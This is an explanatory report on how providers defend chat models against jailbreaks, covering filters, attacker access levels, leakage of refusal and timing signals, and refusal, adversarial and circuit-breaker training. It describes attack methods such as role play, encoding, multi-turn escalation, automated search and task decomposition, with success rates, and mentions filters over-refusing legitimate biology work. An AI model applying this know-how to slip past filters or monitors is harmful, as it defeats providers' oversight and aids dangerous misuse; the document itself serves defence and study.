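# Defending Deployed Language Models Against Jailbreaks by Users Who See Only the Chat Interface

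## What a jailbreak is and what a provider puts in its way

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a language model so that it gives help its provider means to withhold. The language model is the program behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, and the provider is the company that runs it, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Providers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a biological weapon, and add further safeguards. People who want the withheld help look for wordings that get past these defenses. Most of them can only send messages and read replies in a chat window, while the model and its safeguards run on the provider's computers.

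### How a conversation becomes a reply

A language model takes a text and computes which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next. To produce a reply, the provider's software gives the model the whole conversation as a single text. The model adds a token, and the software feeds the longer text back to it, repeating until the reply is complete. The text usually begins with the *system prompt*, instructions from the provider or from a developer who builds on the model. The user's messages and the model's earlier replies follow in order.

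The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes the usual stages of training in its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The first stage, pre-training, uses huge amounts of internet text to teach the model general patterns of language and a great deal of knowledge. Developers then fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of good sample answers, and after that they reward it for answers that people prefer. Refusals come mostly from these later stages. *Refusal training* changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it declines harmful requests.

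Refusal training makes harmful answers unlikely, but it doesn't remove the knowledge of chemistry or the programming skill behind them. Answering a pharmacist's question takes much of the same knowledge. Developers could try to remove the dangerous parts by cleaning the training data or by making the model "unlearn" them afterwards. NIST reports that cleaning can leave a model worse at generalising and at detecting harmful content, and that attackers have recovered supposedly unlearned material. Much of the knowledge therefore stays in the model, and a prompt that makes a helpful answer the likely continuation can still bring it out.

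A second weakness is that instructions and data reach the model through one channel, so the system prompt and a user's message arrive as parts of the same sequence. NIST compares this with the flaw behind SQL injection, an attack in which someone types a database command into a field meant for a name or a number. A model can learn to give the system prompt more weight, but a clever enough message may overcome that learned tendency.

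### What counts as a jailbreak

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, write the definition in symbols. Take a harmful request P_harm that the model M would normally refuse. The attacker applies some transformation T to it, which gives the jailbreak prompt P_j = T(P_harm), and the model returns a reply R = M(P_j). The jailbreak succeeds if

Judge(R, P_harm) = true,

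that is, if a judge decides that the reply fulfils the intent of the original request. The judge looks at P_harm and ignores P_j, because the transformation may have changed the wording beyond recognition. If the attacker wraps a chemistry question in a short story, and the model writes the story but leaves out the chemistry, the attempt has failed. The share of attempts that succeed is the *attack success rate*. For a commercial chatbot, M should stand for the whole *target system*, meaning everything the provider runs between the user's message and the reply.

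A jailbreak attempt is deliberate, unlike an ordinary model error. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes jailbreak attempts as "deliberate efforts by users to bypass safety guardrails". A chatbot that gives a wrong dose to someone who asked in good faith has made an ordinary error. A model that simply answers a blunt harmful request has a safeguard failure, but this falls outside Xu and colleagues' definition of a jailbreak, which requires a request the model would normally refuse.

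Prompt injection is easy to confuse with jailbreaking. In a prompt injection, a third party puts instructions in text that a user's AI assistant will read, such as an email in the user's inbox, and the assistant acts on them. The user is often the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. Usage varies, however. NIST calls the email case "indirect" prompt injection, and uses "direct" prompt injection for a user whose own instructions compete with the system prompt. Learn Prompting, a teaching site, defines prompt injection as overriding a developer's instructions with untrusted user input, and notes that people often conflate the term with jailbreaking. The two attacks can also overlap, since a third party can hide a jailbreak inside a document. The distinction matters to a provider because checking who holds an account may deter a jailbreaker but does little when the account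 holder is the one under attack.

Finally, some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone who downloads them can retrain the model until it stops refusing, and the filters on the developer's servers don't apply to the copy. Retraining requires control of the model itself, so a *black-box attacker*, who can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see weights or internal scores, has to work through prompts.

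### One message through a deployed system

When a user asks a commercial chatbot a question about a virus, the provider typically checks the account, runs the message through an input filter, sends it to the trained model with a system prompt, runs the reply through an output filter, and monitors afterwards. Companies arrange these safeguards differently.

The account check looks at the user rather than the message. Providers can verify the identity of users or organisations, cut off those who break the rules, and reserve some abilities for people they have vetted. Before releasing its model Astra, OpenAI said that only a group of testers would at first be able to use it for advanced cybersecurity work. Anthropic has a verification programme for people whose defensive security work triggers its safeguards.

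The input filter comes next. A *filter* is a separate classifier, usually a smaller AI system, that reads prompts, replies or both and can block them. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the company runs such filters on every request to Claude Fable, its most capable generally available line. The filters check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. If the virus question triggers the biology filter, a less capable model, Opus 5, answers it instead and the user sees a notice. If a user tries to extract the model's reasoning, no model answers.

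If the message passes the filter, the model receives it with the system prompt in front. The system prompt can contain safety rules and instructions to treat the user's text with care. Refusal training may still lead the model to decline. Some providers also monitor the model's computation as it happens. Anthropic uses a probe, a classifier that takes very little compute and reads the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes for each token. The nonprofit research group FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), also lists monitors that read a model's written reasoning before it answers.

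The output filter checks what the model writes and can stop a reply midway. Some replies look innocent without the prompt, for example when the attacker has told the model to use code words. Anthropic therefore replaced its separate input and output filters with an *exchange classifier*, which checks the prompt and reply together.

Monitoring continues after the user has the reply. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that commercial developers watch for improper use of their deployed models, and that one restricts users who violate its policies. Providers can also look for suspicious patterns across many requests, which a filter that judges each message alone would miss.

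*Red teaming*, which is separate from this path, means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Cybersecurity teams commonly do this to computer networks, acting as an adversary. The testers may get far more access than a real attacker would. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models without any guardrails. Testers with that much access can tell which part of the system stopped an attack, while an outsider mostly has to guess.

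### The main kinds of jailbreak

Xu and colleagues count seven types of attack, and Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) work with 67 techniques in *AI Security Leaderboard*, the full report on FAR.AI's tests. But four broad kinds are enough for most purposes.

Disguised wording puts a request in a form the model can still understand, such as an encoding or a less common language. It works when refusal training covered that form less thoroughly than the rest of the model's training did. NIST calls this gap "mismatched generalization".

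Role play gives the model a persona or fictional setting that the harmful answer fits. Training has rewarded the model both for following instructions and for refusing harmful requests, and the prompt makes these two objectives conflict.

Gradual escalation spreads the request over several turns, beginning with harmless ones. Constantin (2026) reports in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that researchers at the networking company Cisco drew biological weapons information from major chatbots within five turns, with attack success rates as high as 88%. Persistence also worked in a covert exercise by GAO in spring 2026. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all refused the investigators at first, but that in under 12 hours per chatbot, the investigators obtained information from each one that GAO judged viable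 for planning an attack. Four tests in two scenarios are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that a chatbot can refuse at first and still provide dangerous information later.

In automated search, a program looks for prompts that work as jailbreaks. Commonly, an attacking model writes prompts, the target answers them, and a judging model scores the answers to guide the next round. The attacker only needs to be able to send queries to the target. Timm and colleagues call such methods "dynamic" because the attack changes in response to the target, and they left these methods out of the first version of their tests. An *adaptive attacker* is someone who changes method in response to the particular defence, either by hand or with a program.

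Real attacks usually mix these kinds. Timm and colleagues count more than 100 million distinct combinations of their 67 techniques, even with restrictions on which ones can be combined. They also rewrote most of the techniques they found in papers and on forums, because they expected providers to have patched the widely shared wordings. New attacks reuse the mechanism of earlier ones rather than the wording, so a list of known bad prompts gives a provider little protection. Providers worry most about *universal jailbreaks*, in which a single technique or combination works on most or all harmful requests in a domain.

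### What defence costs, and where providers spend the most

A system that refused every request would be immune to jailbreaks but useless. Xu and colleagues point out that a crude evaluation would still rate it as robust. Real defences also refuse some harmless requests, and they require extra computation. Some run the model several times for a single question.

According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first generation of its filters increased computing by 23.7% and added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on harmless queries. The next generation adds about 1% to computing, and it refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of real traffic. It uses less computing mainly because a probe that needs little of it screens all traffic, and a more demanding classifier runs only on what the probe flags.

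These averages don't show how unevenly refusals are spread across users. A virologist may be refused every day, while someone planning a holiday will probably never be refused. Constantin reports that chatbots' safeguards also blocked the CDC, the US public health agency. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might flag legitimate activity as cyber misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

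Providers accept these drawbacks in biology, chemistry and cyberattack because models have become very good at them and the possible harm is so large. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work, and that in 2025 they began to complete cyber tasks that typically require ten years' experience. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates Astra as the company's first model at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools, and without a person guiding each step, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them. The misuse risk from a jailbreak depends on its *capability gain*, the help it gives an attacker beyond the tools already available elsewhere, which is almost zero if the jailbreak only produces rude jokes.

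In biology, good and bad uses also look alike. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers must grow the pathogen they want to protect people from. The company could not separate good uses from bad precisely enough in time for the launch, so it released Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Many of these fell in what it calls a *safety margin*, the probably harmless requests that a filter blocks on purpose so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic retrained the filter in August 2026, and in its own tests biology questions went to the weaker model about 85% less often. The filter still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional drug development.

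Other providers have gone less far. FAR.AI's tests in July 2026 found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but found one for xAI's Grok 4.5 at a cost of about $58. The tests used a fixed set of fairly accessible techniques, so they don't show that the first two systems are secure. That limitation casts less doubt on the Grok result, and an attacker can try another chatbot if one refuses.

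## What lies outside the attacker's boundary

An attacker at the chat window can query the target system but cannot inspect its internals. The *attacker's boundary* separates what the attacker controls or observes from what the defender keeps private, which usually includes the weights, the filters and the system prompt. Researchers place this boundary differently, but often use the same term, "black-box", so results from two studies may apply to quite different attackers.

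An attacker has to get past the whole target system, not just the model. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DoubtProbe*, a study of a filter for prompts, write the attacker's aim as finding the prompt Q that maximises

Pr[DEF(Q) = Pass and JUDGE(R) = True].

Here DEF(Q) is the filter's decision, R is the model's reply, and JUDGE checks whether the reply is harmful. The formula uses a probability because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. A prompt fails if the filter blocks it or the model refuses it.

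### Three levels of access

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, a study of twelve published defences, distinguish three levels of access.

An attacker with full ("white-box") access has the model's architecture and weights, can inspect its internal states, and can calculate gradients. A gradient shows how much a small change in each part of the input would raise or lower an output, so the attacker can use it to estimate which changes to a prompt would make a refusal less likely.

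At the middle level, the attacker can't see inside the model but receives its logits as well as its text. Logits are scores that show how strongly the model favoured each possible next token. Suppose a change to the prompt lowers the chance of a refusal from 99% to 90%. The attacker will probably still read a refusal, but can tell from the scores that the change helped.

At the lowest level, an attacker using a chat window sees only the finished text, or a label such as "blocked" with no confidence score. The attacker can then detect the improvement from 99% to 90% only by repeating the prompt many times.

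Lacking access to gradients limits an attacker less than one might expect. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable, because text is made of separate tokens and a small change in wording can have a large, unpredictable effect. A black-box attacker can still use methods that work on the text directly, which they generally recommend, or write attacks by hand, and they note that people often outperform automated attacks.

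They also assume that the attacker has plenty of computing power, since they want to know whether a defence works at all rather than how much effort it takes to break. A provider has reason to care about the effort too, because it is more likely to notice an attack that takes 100,000 queries than one that takes ten.

### What the attacker knows

An attacker with very little access may still know a great deal about the system from published papers, leaks, or earlier attempts. NIST's classification of attacks on predictive models therefore lists an attacker's capabilities, such as sending queries, separately from the attacker's knowledge. NIST uses "black-box" for an attacker who knows little or nothing about how the system works. Nasr and colleagues use it for an attacker with limited access, who may know the defence's design in detail.

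In *AlcaTRAz*, Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026) present a defence that inserts punctuation into a prompt before the model reads it, following a rule that a program has learned. They distinguish three kinds of attacker by how much each knows about the defence. A *defence-unaware* attacker writes jailbreaks for the undefended model and doesn't know that there is a defence. A *defence-aware* attacker knows that a defence of this kind is running, but not the particular rule. A *rule-aware* attacker knows the exact rule and can rework prompts until they succeed against the defended system.

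The experiments used fixed jailbreak prompts, so they tested the defence only against attackers unaware of it. Reš and colleagues acknowledge this and claim no robustness against an attacker who knows the rule. They consider an attacker who knows that a defence exists realistic, but didn't test that case separately. Providers of commercial chatbots should probably plan for at least this attacker, since anyone who has seen a block notice knows that a filter exists.

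Security engineers usually go further and assume that the attacker knows the whole design. The idea goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. An army can quickly replace a stolen key, but a design is known to many people and is hard to change. Nasr and colleagues apply *Kerckhoffs's principle* to tests of language models, so that a defence doesn't appear strong merely because the attacker doesn't know how it works.

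The comparison with ciphers is imperfect because a chatbot's defences have no close equivalent of a key. A filter's weights are secret, but an attacker can learn how the filter behaves by sending it messages. Cryptographers can also prove some schemes secure under stated conditions, while NIST notes that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms. Nasr and colleagues add that a defence isn't hard to break in the way a cipher is if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in a day.

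Some researchers assume a less informed attacker. *AISA* (Song, Xie and Yin, 2026) assumes that the attacker doesn't know which defence is running. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) assumes that the attacker knows only what the replies reveal. These assumptions suit someone who copies a prompt from a forum, which Song and colleagues describe as the most common situation. They are less safe for a persistent attacker, and they are false for some systems. For example, Anthropic has described its filters publicly, including in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026).

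Keeping the provider's exact rule private can still be useful, because the attacker then has to spend time and queries finding it. Kerckhoffs's principle only requires that a defence keep working once the secret is out.

### Two meanings of "black-box defence"

The phrase "black-box defence" can mean a defence against attackers who have no access to the model's internals. It can also mean a defence built by someone who doesn't have that access either.

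DoubtProbe (Yin and colleagues) and AlcaTRAz (Reš and colleagues) are black-box defences in both senses. DoubtProbe's defender can use only the incoming prompt and its own analysis of it, while AlcaTRAz's can use only the text of the prompt. Both groups tested on models with downloadable weights (33 models for AlcaTRAz) but deliberately did not use the weights. They wanted defences that would also work for a company that reaches another firm's model through an API (a connection for software rather than for people). Such a defence can also stay in place when the company changes models.

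The model's provider can read the model's internals while defending against people who can't. Song and colleagues assume this arrangement. Just before the model starts its reply, their defence takes readings from 16 attention heads, components that relate each token to the ones before it. It uses these readings to estimate the prompt's risk.

Access to the model's internals gives a provider a practical advantage. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares probes on the model's internals with separate classifiers that read the text, using about 7,000 exchanges from human red teaming. A probe and a separate classifier made more independent errors than two separate classifiers did, so each was more likely to catch what the other missed. A provider that read only text because its attackers see only text would lose this benefit.

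The following studies all consider a user who attacks through prompts, but they give the two sides different resources.

| Study | What the attacker has | What the defender can use |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | The target's replies, and open models to practise on | The model's weights and internal states |
| Yin and colleagues | The final reply or a refusal | The prompt |
| Reš and colleagues | Fixed jailbreaks written without regard to the defence | The prompt |
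| Bayoumi and colleagues | Replies, and a verdict on each attempt | The prompt and the reply |

### What crosses the boundary

The attacker learns most from the text of the replies, which may contain traces of hidden instructions as well as the answer. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) deals with programs that reconstruct a system prompt through repeated queries, using each reply to choose the next query. The study's defence, AdvGuard, checks for this pattern and gives suspicious queries one standard denial, which leaves the attacker less new text to work from.

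Refusals also give the attacker information. A model usually writes a new refusal for each request and may mention the part it won't help with, so the attacker can learn what to reword. In *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary refusals help automated attacks because a program can use them to improve a weak first attempt.

A block notice from a filter often looks different from a refusal by the model, so the attacker can tell which safeguard to work on. Announcing a switch to a weaker model, as Anthropic does when a filter on Claude Fable is triggered, gives the attacker the same information. Leaving out the announcement might not hide the switch. *AdaptPrint* (2026) presents a method for identifying the model behind a service from its replies, but the method assumes that the model stays the same throughout the test, so a switch lasting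 a single message would be harder to detect.

The timing of a refusal can also hint at which filter caused it. An immediate refusal suggests that a filter blocked the prompt, while a reply that breaks off halfway suggests a filter on the output. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, explain why providers can't easily avoid such differences. A filter that reads only the prompt can finish while the model is still processing that prompt, so it adds no visible delay. A filter that reads the reply must either hold the text back, which makes the user wait for the first word, or let the text appear as the model writes it, in which case the user may have read part of the reply before the filter blocks it.

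Timing leaks can arise unintentionally. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes one in speculative decoding, which speeds up a model by drafting several tokens and keeping those that pass a check. Packet sizes can reveal how many drafted tokens the system accepted, and researchers used this information to recognise queries with over 90% accuracy. The leak exposed queries rather than a filter's decisions, but it came from an ordinary speed improvement that a provider might never think to examine as a security risk.

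### Why a yes or no is enough

Even if a provider removes every explanation and hides every difference in timing, the attacker still learns whether each request was answered or blocked. One such result reveals very little, but an attacker who compares the results of many slightly different requests can gradually work out the boundary between what the filter allows and what it blocks. In UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026), an automated attack used only this signal to find universal jailbreaks against filters deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI, although it took hundreds of thousands of queries on accounts exempt from bans.

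Sun and colleagues tested how much the signal helps in a different kind of attack, where the attacker splits a harmful task into requests that look harmless one by one, then combines the answers. They built 91 such tasks and collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of work. An attacker that learned only from whether each request was allowed or blocked succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one that kept to a fixed profile.

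They also prove a limit for this setting. If a defence may block only a small, fixed share of the matching harmless requests, the attacker's chance of success approaches certainty as the number of retries grows. A simplified calculation gives the intuition. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of getting through, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

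If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred independent attempts, and a more than 99% chance in five hundred. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from the results can raise the chance of success per attempt. The defender could lower that chance by blocking more requests, but would then turn away more of the honest users who send similar ones.

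Retrying helps even when the attacker learns almost nothing. Bayoumi and colleagues gave an attacking program ten attempts at each of 100 harmful requests to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. A fixed set of prompts had succeeded on 33 of them. The program succeeded on 72 when it could see the model's replies, and on 70 when the researchers told it only that each attempt had failed. Against the strongest defence in the study, the fixed prompts succeeded on 11 requests, the program with visible replies on 48, and the program with hidden replies on 41. Neither difference between visible and hidden replies was statistically significant.

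Bayoumi and colleagues conclude that making refusals less informative is unlikely to help much. This conclusion is reasonable for a short attack on a model like the one they tested, where most of the gain came from trying different prompts. But ten attempts give an attacker little chance to learn from the replies, and the test covered only one model. Over a campaign as long as UK AISI's, the small amount of information in each reply adds up, so the experiment doesn't show that providers can disclose such information freely.

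### What hiding the signal costs honest users

A system has to slow its fast replies to hide a difference in timing. *Mirage* (2026) measures the added delay for a leak from a cache, a store of earlier computation that the system can reuse. A fast reply may reveal that someone has recently sent the same text. In a test with a small Qwen model, delaying every fast reply to match the slow ones raised the wait from about 44 to 476 milliseconds. A setting that left a small window without added delay brought the wait back to 44 milliseconds, and the attacker's guesses were still no better than chance. The same compromise may not work for a filter, where the attacker wants to learn something else.

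A service can hold back a reply until the filter has decided without adding much delay. DoubtProbe analyses the prompt while the model writes, and releases nothing until the analysis is complete. Yin and colleagues found that this defence increased total delay by about 5%. They used only five prompts of each type and ran one request at a time, so the increase could be different on a busy service.

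A more radical defense sends the attacker a false signal. In ProAct, a system built by Zhao and colleagues, when the model refuses a request, a second model replaces the refusal with harmless text that looks like a successful jailbreak, and a third model checks whether the imitation is convincing. An automated attacker stops searching once it registers a success. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, ProAct reduced the success rate of one multi-turn attack program from 54% to 29% against GPT-5-mini, and from 100% to 9% against the open model GPT-OSS-20B. A person who tries to use the fake answer may well notice that it is worthless and keep attacking.

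Zhao and colleagues trigger ProAct only after a refusal because fake answers would confuse ordinary users. But models sometimes refuse harmless questions too. A toxicologist who would have known to look elsewhere after a refusal might instead receive nonsense presented as an answer. A vague standard denial causes a milder form of this problem, since an honest user can't tell whether to rephrase the question, apply for special access or give up. A silent switch to a weaker model may leave people relying on a worse answer than they realize.

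### Where the line runs in hard cases

An application developer's system prompt is part of the defence against the application's ordinary users. But if the developer is the attacker, the prompt is on the attacker's side of the boundary, so safety instructions in it offer no protection. Song and colleagues point out that providers typically keep a more basic safety instruction at a deeper level, which the developer can't edit. The developer is still a black-box attacker if the service returns only text. If it also returned token scores, the developer would have the middle level of access.

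An attacker can also practise on a model with downloadable weights. Song and colleagues allow full access to this practice model, including its gradients, and still class the final attack as strictly black-box because the attacker can only query the real target. The provider never sees the attempts that fail in practice. However, attacks that work on the practice model may fail on the target. In the study by Bayoumi and colleagues, only 7% of the attacks that beat a defended Qwen model also worked when the researchers tried them once on a Llama model behind the same defence. Both models were small, so the figure may not apply to commercial systems. Even a 7% success rate could be useful to an attacker who can prepare hundreds of prompts in private.

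A provider that publishes its system prompt increases the attacker's knowledge but not their level of access. The attacker can read the instructions but not change them, and the weights and filter scores remain hidden. The same is true if someone reconstructs the prompt from the model's replies. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, publication should change little, because the provider should already have tested the prompt assuming attackers could read it.

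One person with many accounts still receives only text through each, so the boundary has to enclose everything that person sees across all of them. Sun and colleagues use *linkable group* for requests that the service can connect with each other, and *access coalition* for requests whose answers reach the same party. These groups can differ. For example, three accounts might each ask for one harmless part of a harmful task. They may belong to three strangers with ordinary projects, or to one person who will put the parts together. The provider cannot see what users do outside the chat, and if its records are identical in both cases, no rule based on those records alone can treat the cases differently.

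Finally, testers may show the attacker the filter's score for each prompt. This gives the attacker the middle level of access to the filter, even if the language model remains closed. NIST explains that evaluators grant extra knowledge in order to test a system against the worst case. If a defence withstands an attacker who can see the scores, it should also withstand an equally capable attacker who can't. If it fails, an outsider might still need far more attempts to break it, or might be unable to break it at all. Bayoumi and colleagues gave their attacking program verdicts from the classifier they used to mark the results, not scores from the defence. These verdicts stood in for a person's judgement of whether the reply was useful. They indicated that an attempt had failed, but not how close it had come to passing the defence.

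## Refusal training

Refusal training changes the model's weights, so it applies to every reply without a separate system having to read the conversation. Xu and colleagues find it among the most common defences in research, partly because developers pay for it mainly in advance and it adds very little to the cost of each reply. But they have to repeat it for every new model, which takes a lot of computing power, expertise and good data.

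### Teaching a model to decline

Pre-training alone doesn't give a model a consistent policy on harmful requests. A pre-trained model may continue a harmful question with an answer, more questions or a refusal, since internet text contains all of these. Song and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, that its makers had trained for maximum helpfulness without safety constraints. On two standard sets of harmful requests, over 45% of its replies were either refusals or only slightly helpful. They suggest that the model acquired this caution in pre-training, but some of the unhelpful replies may reflect a small model's lack of skill, because the figure counts weak answers together with refusals.

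Developers begin refusal training with sample conversations, some pairing a harmful request with a refusal and others pairing a harmless request with a useful answer. The best harmless requests sound alarming, such as a question about how to kill a frozen program. Training raises the probability of each token in the sample reply, given everything before it. If the samples contained only refusals, the model could fit them perfectly by refusing everything.

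Next come comparisons. The model writes two replies to the same prompt, and a person, or another model working from written rules, picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives a reply y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). They fit the scores so that the probability of a rater preferring reply y₁ to reply y₂ is

1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])).

Raters should be equally likely to prefer either of two replies with the same score, and should prefer a reply that scores 2 points higher about 88% of the time.

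Finally, the developers adjust the model to earn high scores. A standard objective is to maximise

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ].

E stands for the average over training prompts x and the model's replies y. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives reply y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the starting model's probability of giving the same reply. The logarithm grows as the model in training becomes more likely to give replies that the starting model would rarely have written. β sets how heavily this drift counts against the reward. Developers include the penalty because the reward model only approximates what people want, and training without the penalty tends to produce strange text that scores well.

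The penalty also limits what training can achieve. In the ideal solution, the probability of each reply is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Suppose the only possible replies are a refusal and a harmful answer, both start out equally likely, and the refusal's score is higher by 5β. Training then makes the refusal about 148 times as likely as the harmful answer, which still has a probability of about 0.7%. This calculation covers only the kinds of prompt that appeared in training. How the model responds to an unfamiliar jailbreak depends on how well the training generalizes.

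### Training against attacks

An ordinary set of harmful requests is a poor stand-in for an attacker, who will use whichever wording works best. Adversarial training therefore puts a search for attacks inside the training process. In symbols, the developer looks for weights θ that achieve

min_θ E_{x∼H} [ max_{T∈A} L(θ, T(x)) ].

Here x is a harmful request from a collection H, and T is a transformation that turns it into a jailbreak, chosen from the set A of attacks that the search can produce. The loss L is large when the model is likely to give the harmful answer. The inner max searches for the attack that produces the highest loss on the current model. The outer min changes the weights to reduce that loss, and then the search starts again against the changed model. Developers usually add a second loss that rewards good answers to harmless requests.

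Training on a fixed list of jailbreaks teaches the model to refuse those prompts and perhaps similar ones, but it leaves out the inner search for the attacks that work best against the newly trained model. Repeating that search is better, but it takes a lot of compute because the developer has to run the model on many candidate prompts for every update.

Even repeating the search for attacks protects a model only against attacks similar to those the search can find. An early example was R2D2, a model that researchers trained in 2024 against GCG, an attack that uses gradients to choose a string of tokens to add to a request. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* reports a 100% attack success rate against R2D2, with GPT-4 as the judge. R2D2 was very sensitive to prompts that contained worked examples, which GCG doesn't produce. The attackers could see token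 scores, which a chat user can't, but the weakness in R2D2's training didn't depend on that access.

OpenAI now uses attacking models for the inner search. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) names one, GPT-Red, and describes tests with attackers that OpenAI had kept out of training. These tests are more informative than rerunning the training attacks because they measure whether the model also resists unfamiliar methods.

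### Circuit breakers

In 2024 Zou, Phan and colleagues proposed *circuit breakers*, a training method that makes a model's computation break down when it starts to produce a harmful answer. They wanted to avoid searching for attacks, because the number of possible jailbreak prompts is practically unlimited, while the harmful answers that attackers want have much in common.

The training uses two collections of text, one of harmful replies and one of ordinary conversations. For each harmful reply, the developer compares the new model's internal activations with the original model's, treating both as arrows in a space with thousands of dimensions. The loss is the cosine of the angle between the arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, and training pushes it down to 0. On ordinary conversations, a different loss keeps the new activations close to the old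 ones. If a jailbreak later gets the model to start a harmful answer, the text tends to degenerate into nonsense.

Zou, Phan and colleagues tested a defence on two small open models, using HarmBench requests and a range of attacks that they had not used in training. The average attack success rate fell from 77% to 10% for one model and from 38% to 4% for the other, while scores on ordinary tasks barely changed. Adaptive attackers later broke the defence, although it had seemed very effective against prompts written for other models.

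### Reasoning about rules, and answering in part

A model that learns only from examples has to infer the rules behind them. In 2024, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI argued that it would be better to teach the model the rules directly. Their method, *deliberative alignment*, applies to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

A model receives a prompt with OpenAI's written safety rules for that type of request, reasons about which rules apply, and answers. A second model, which also has the rules, grades the results, and the developers keep the good ones. They then delete the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining text, so that it learns to recall the rules without being shown them. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the grading model rewards good answers. It doesn't see the chain of thought at this stage, because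 rewarding the right kind of reasoning could teach the model to write reasoning that only looks right.

On StrongREJECT, a test that combines harmful requests with known jailbreaks, the reasoning model o1 scored 0.88 and the older GPT-4o scored 0.37. A score of 1 is fully safe, and only the most effective tenth of the jailbreaks for each request counted. o1 also refused fewer harmless requests. The two models differed in much more than their safety training, so the safety training method can't account for the whole gap.

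Deliberative alignment still does not settle how a model should answer a borderline request. A question about the energy needed to ignite a certain material might come from someone planning a fireworks show or an attack. If the model can only help fully or refuse, it must guess the user's intent, and an attacker with a convincing innocent story gets full help.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, also at OpenAI, described a different target in 2025. Their *safe-completion* training judges the content of the reply and largely ignores the apparent intent of the user. In reinforcement learning, the reward is the product

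r = h · s,

where h is a score for helpfulness and s a score for safety, both between 0 and 1. To take invented numbers, a complete set of dangerous instructions might earn h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal with h = 0.2 and s = 1 would earn 0.2. An answer that explains the general principles, leaves out the dangerous quantities and points to a licensed professional might have h = 0.6 and s = 1, and would earn 0.6. The model therefore has a reason to look for the most useful reply that stays safe.

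OpenAI compared o3, which was trained with the older refusal method, with GPT-5, which was trained with safe-completion. It also trained a pair of models that differed only in which of these methods was used. Safe-completion training made replies safer, especially for requests with both good and bad uses, and more helpful. When replies were harmful, the harm was usually less severe. The matched pair makes this stronger evidence than the comparison between o1 and GPT-4o.

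An attacker who splits a dangerous task into innocent-looking pieces, as in the experiments by Sun and colleagues, may get more from a series of careful partial answers than from a series of refusals. The safety score applies to a single reply, so it can't reflect what the user will combine that reply with.

### Why trained refusals fail

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed two causes in *Jailbroken* (2023). Their evidence comes from early chatbots, but later work still relies on their explanation.

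One reason refusal training fails is that the goal of following instructions competes with the goal of refusing harmful requests. Role play exploits this conflict, and so does a harmless-looking instruction about how the reply should begin. Once the model has started in an agreeable tone, a refusal would be an odd continuation. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt tested this by changing such prompts to ask for a neutral opening instead. The attacks then worked much less often, as one would expect if the conflict between goals had made them succeed.

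The other cause is that refusal training generalises poorly, so requests in disguised wording can get past it. Encoded requests, for example, worked against GPT-4 but not against the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which couldn't decode them. GPT-4 was more vulnerable because it had gained an ability that its safety training didn't cover.

They combined the two weaknesses in a set of attacks, at least one of which succeeded on each of 32 harmful requests based on the developers' own red-teaming material. The two weaknesses need different remedies. Broader training data should help with poor generalisation, but it does less about competing goals, because a useful chatbot has to keep following instructions.

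Qi, Panda and colleagues compared chat models with the pre-trained models they came from in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (ICLR 2025). When given a harmful answer, the two versions predicted very different tokens for its first few words and nearly the same tokens after that. Refusal training seemed to have changed little beyond the first few words of a reply.

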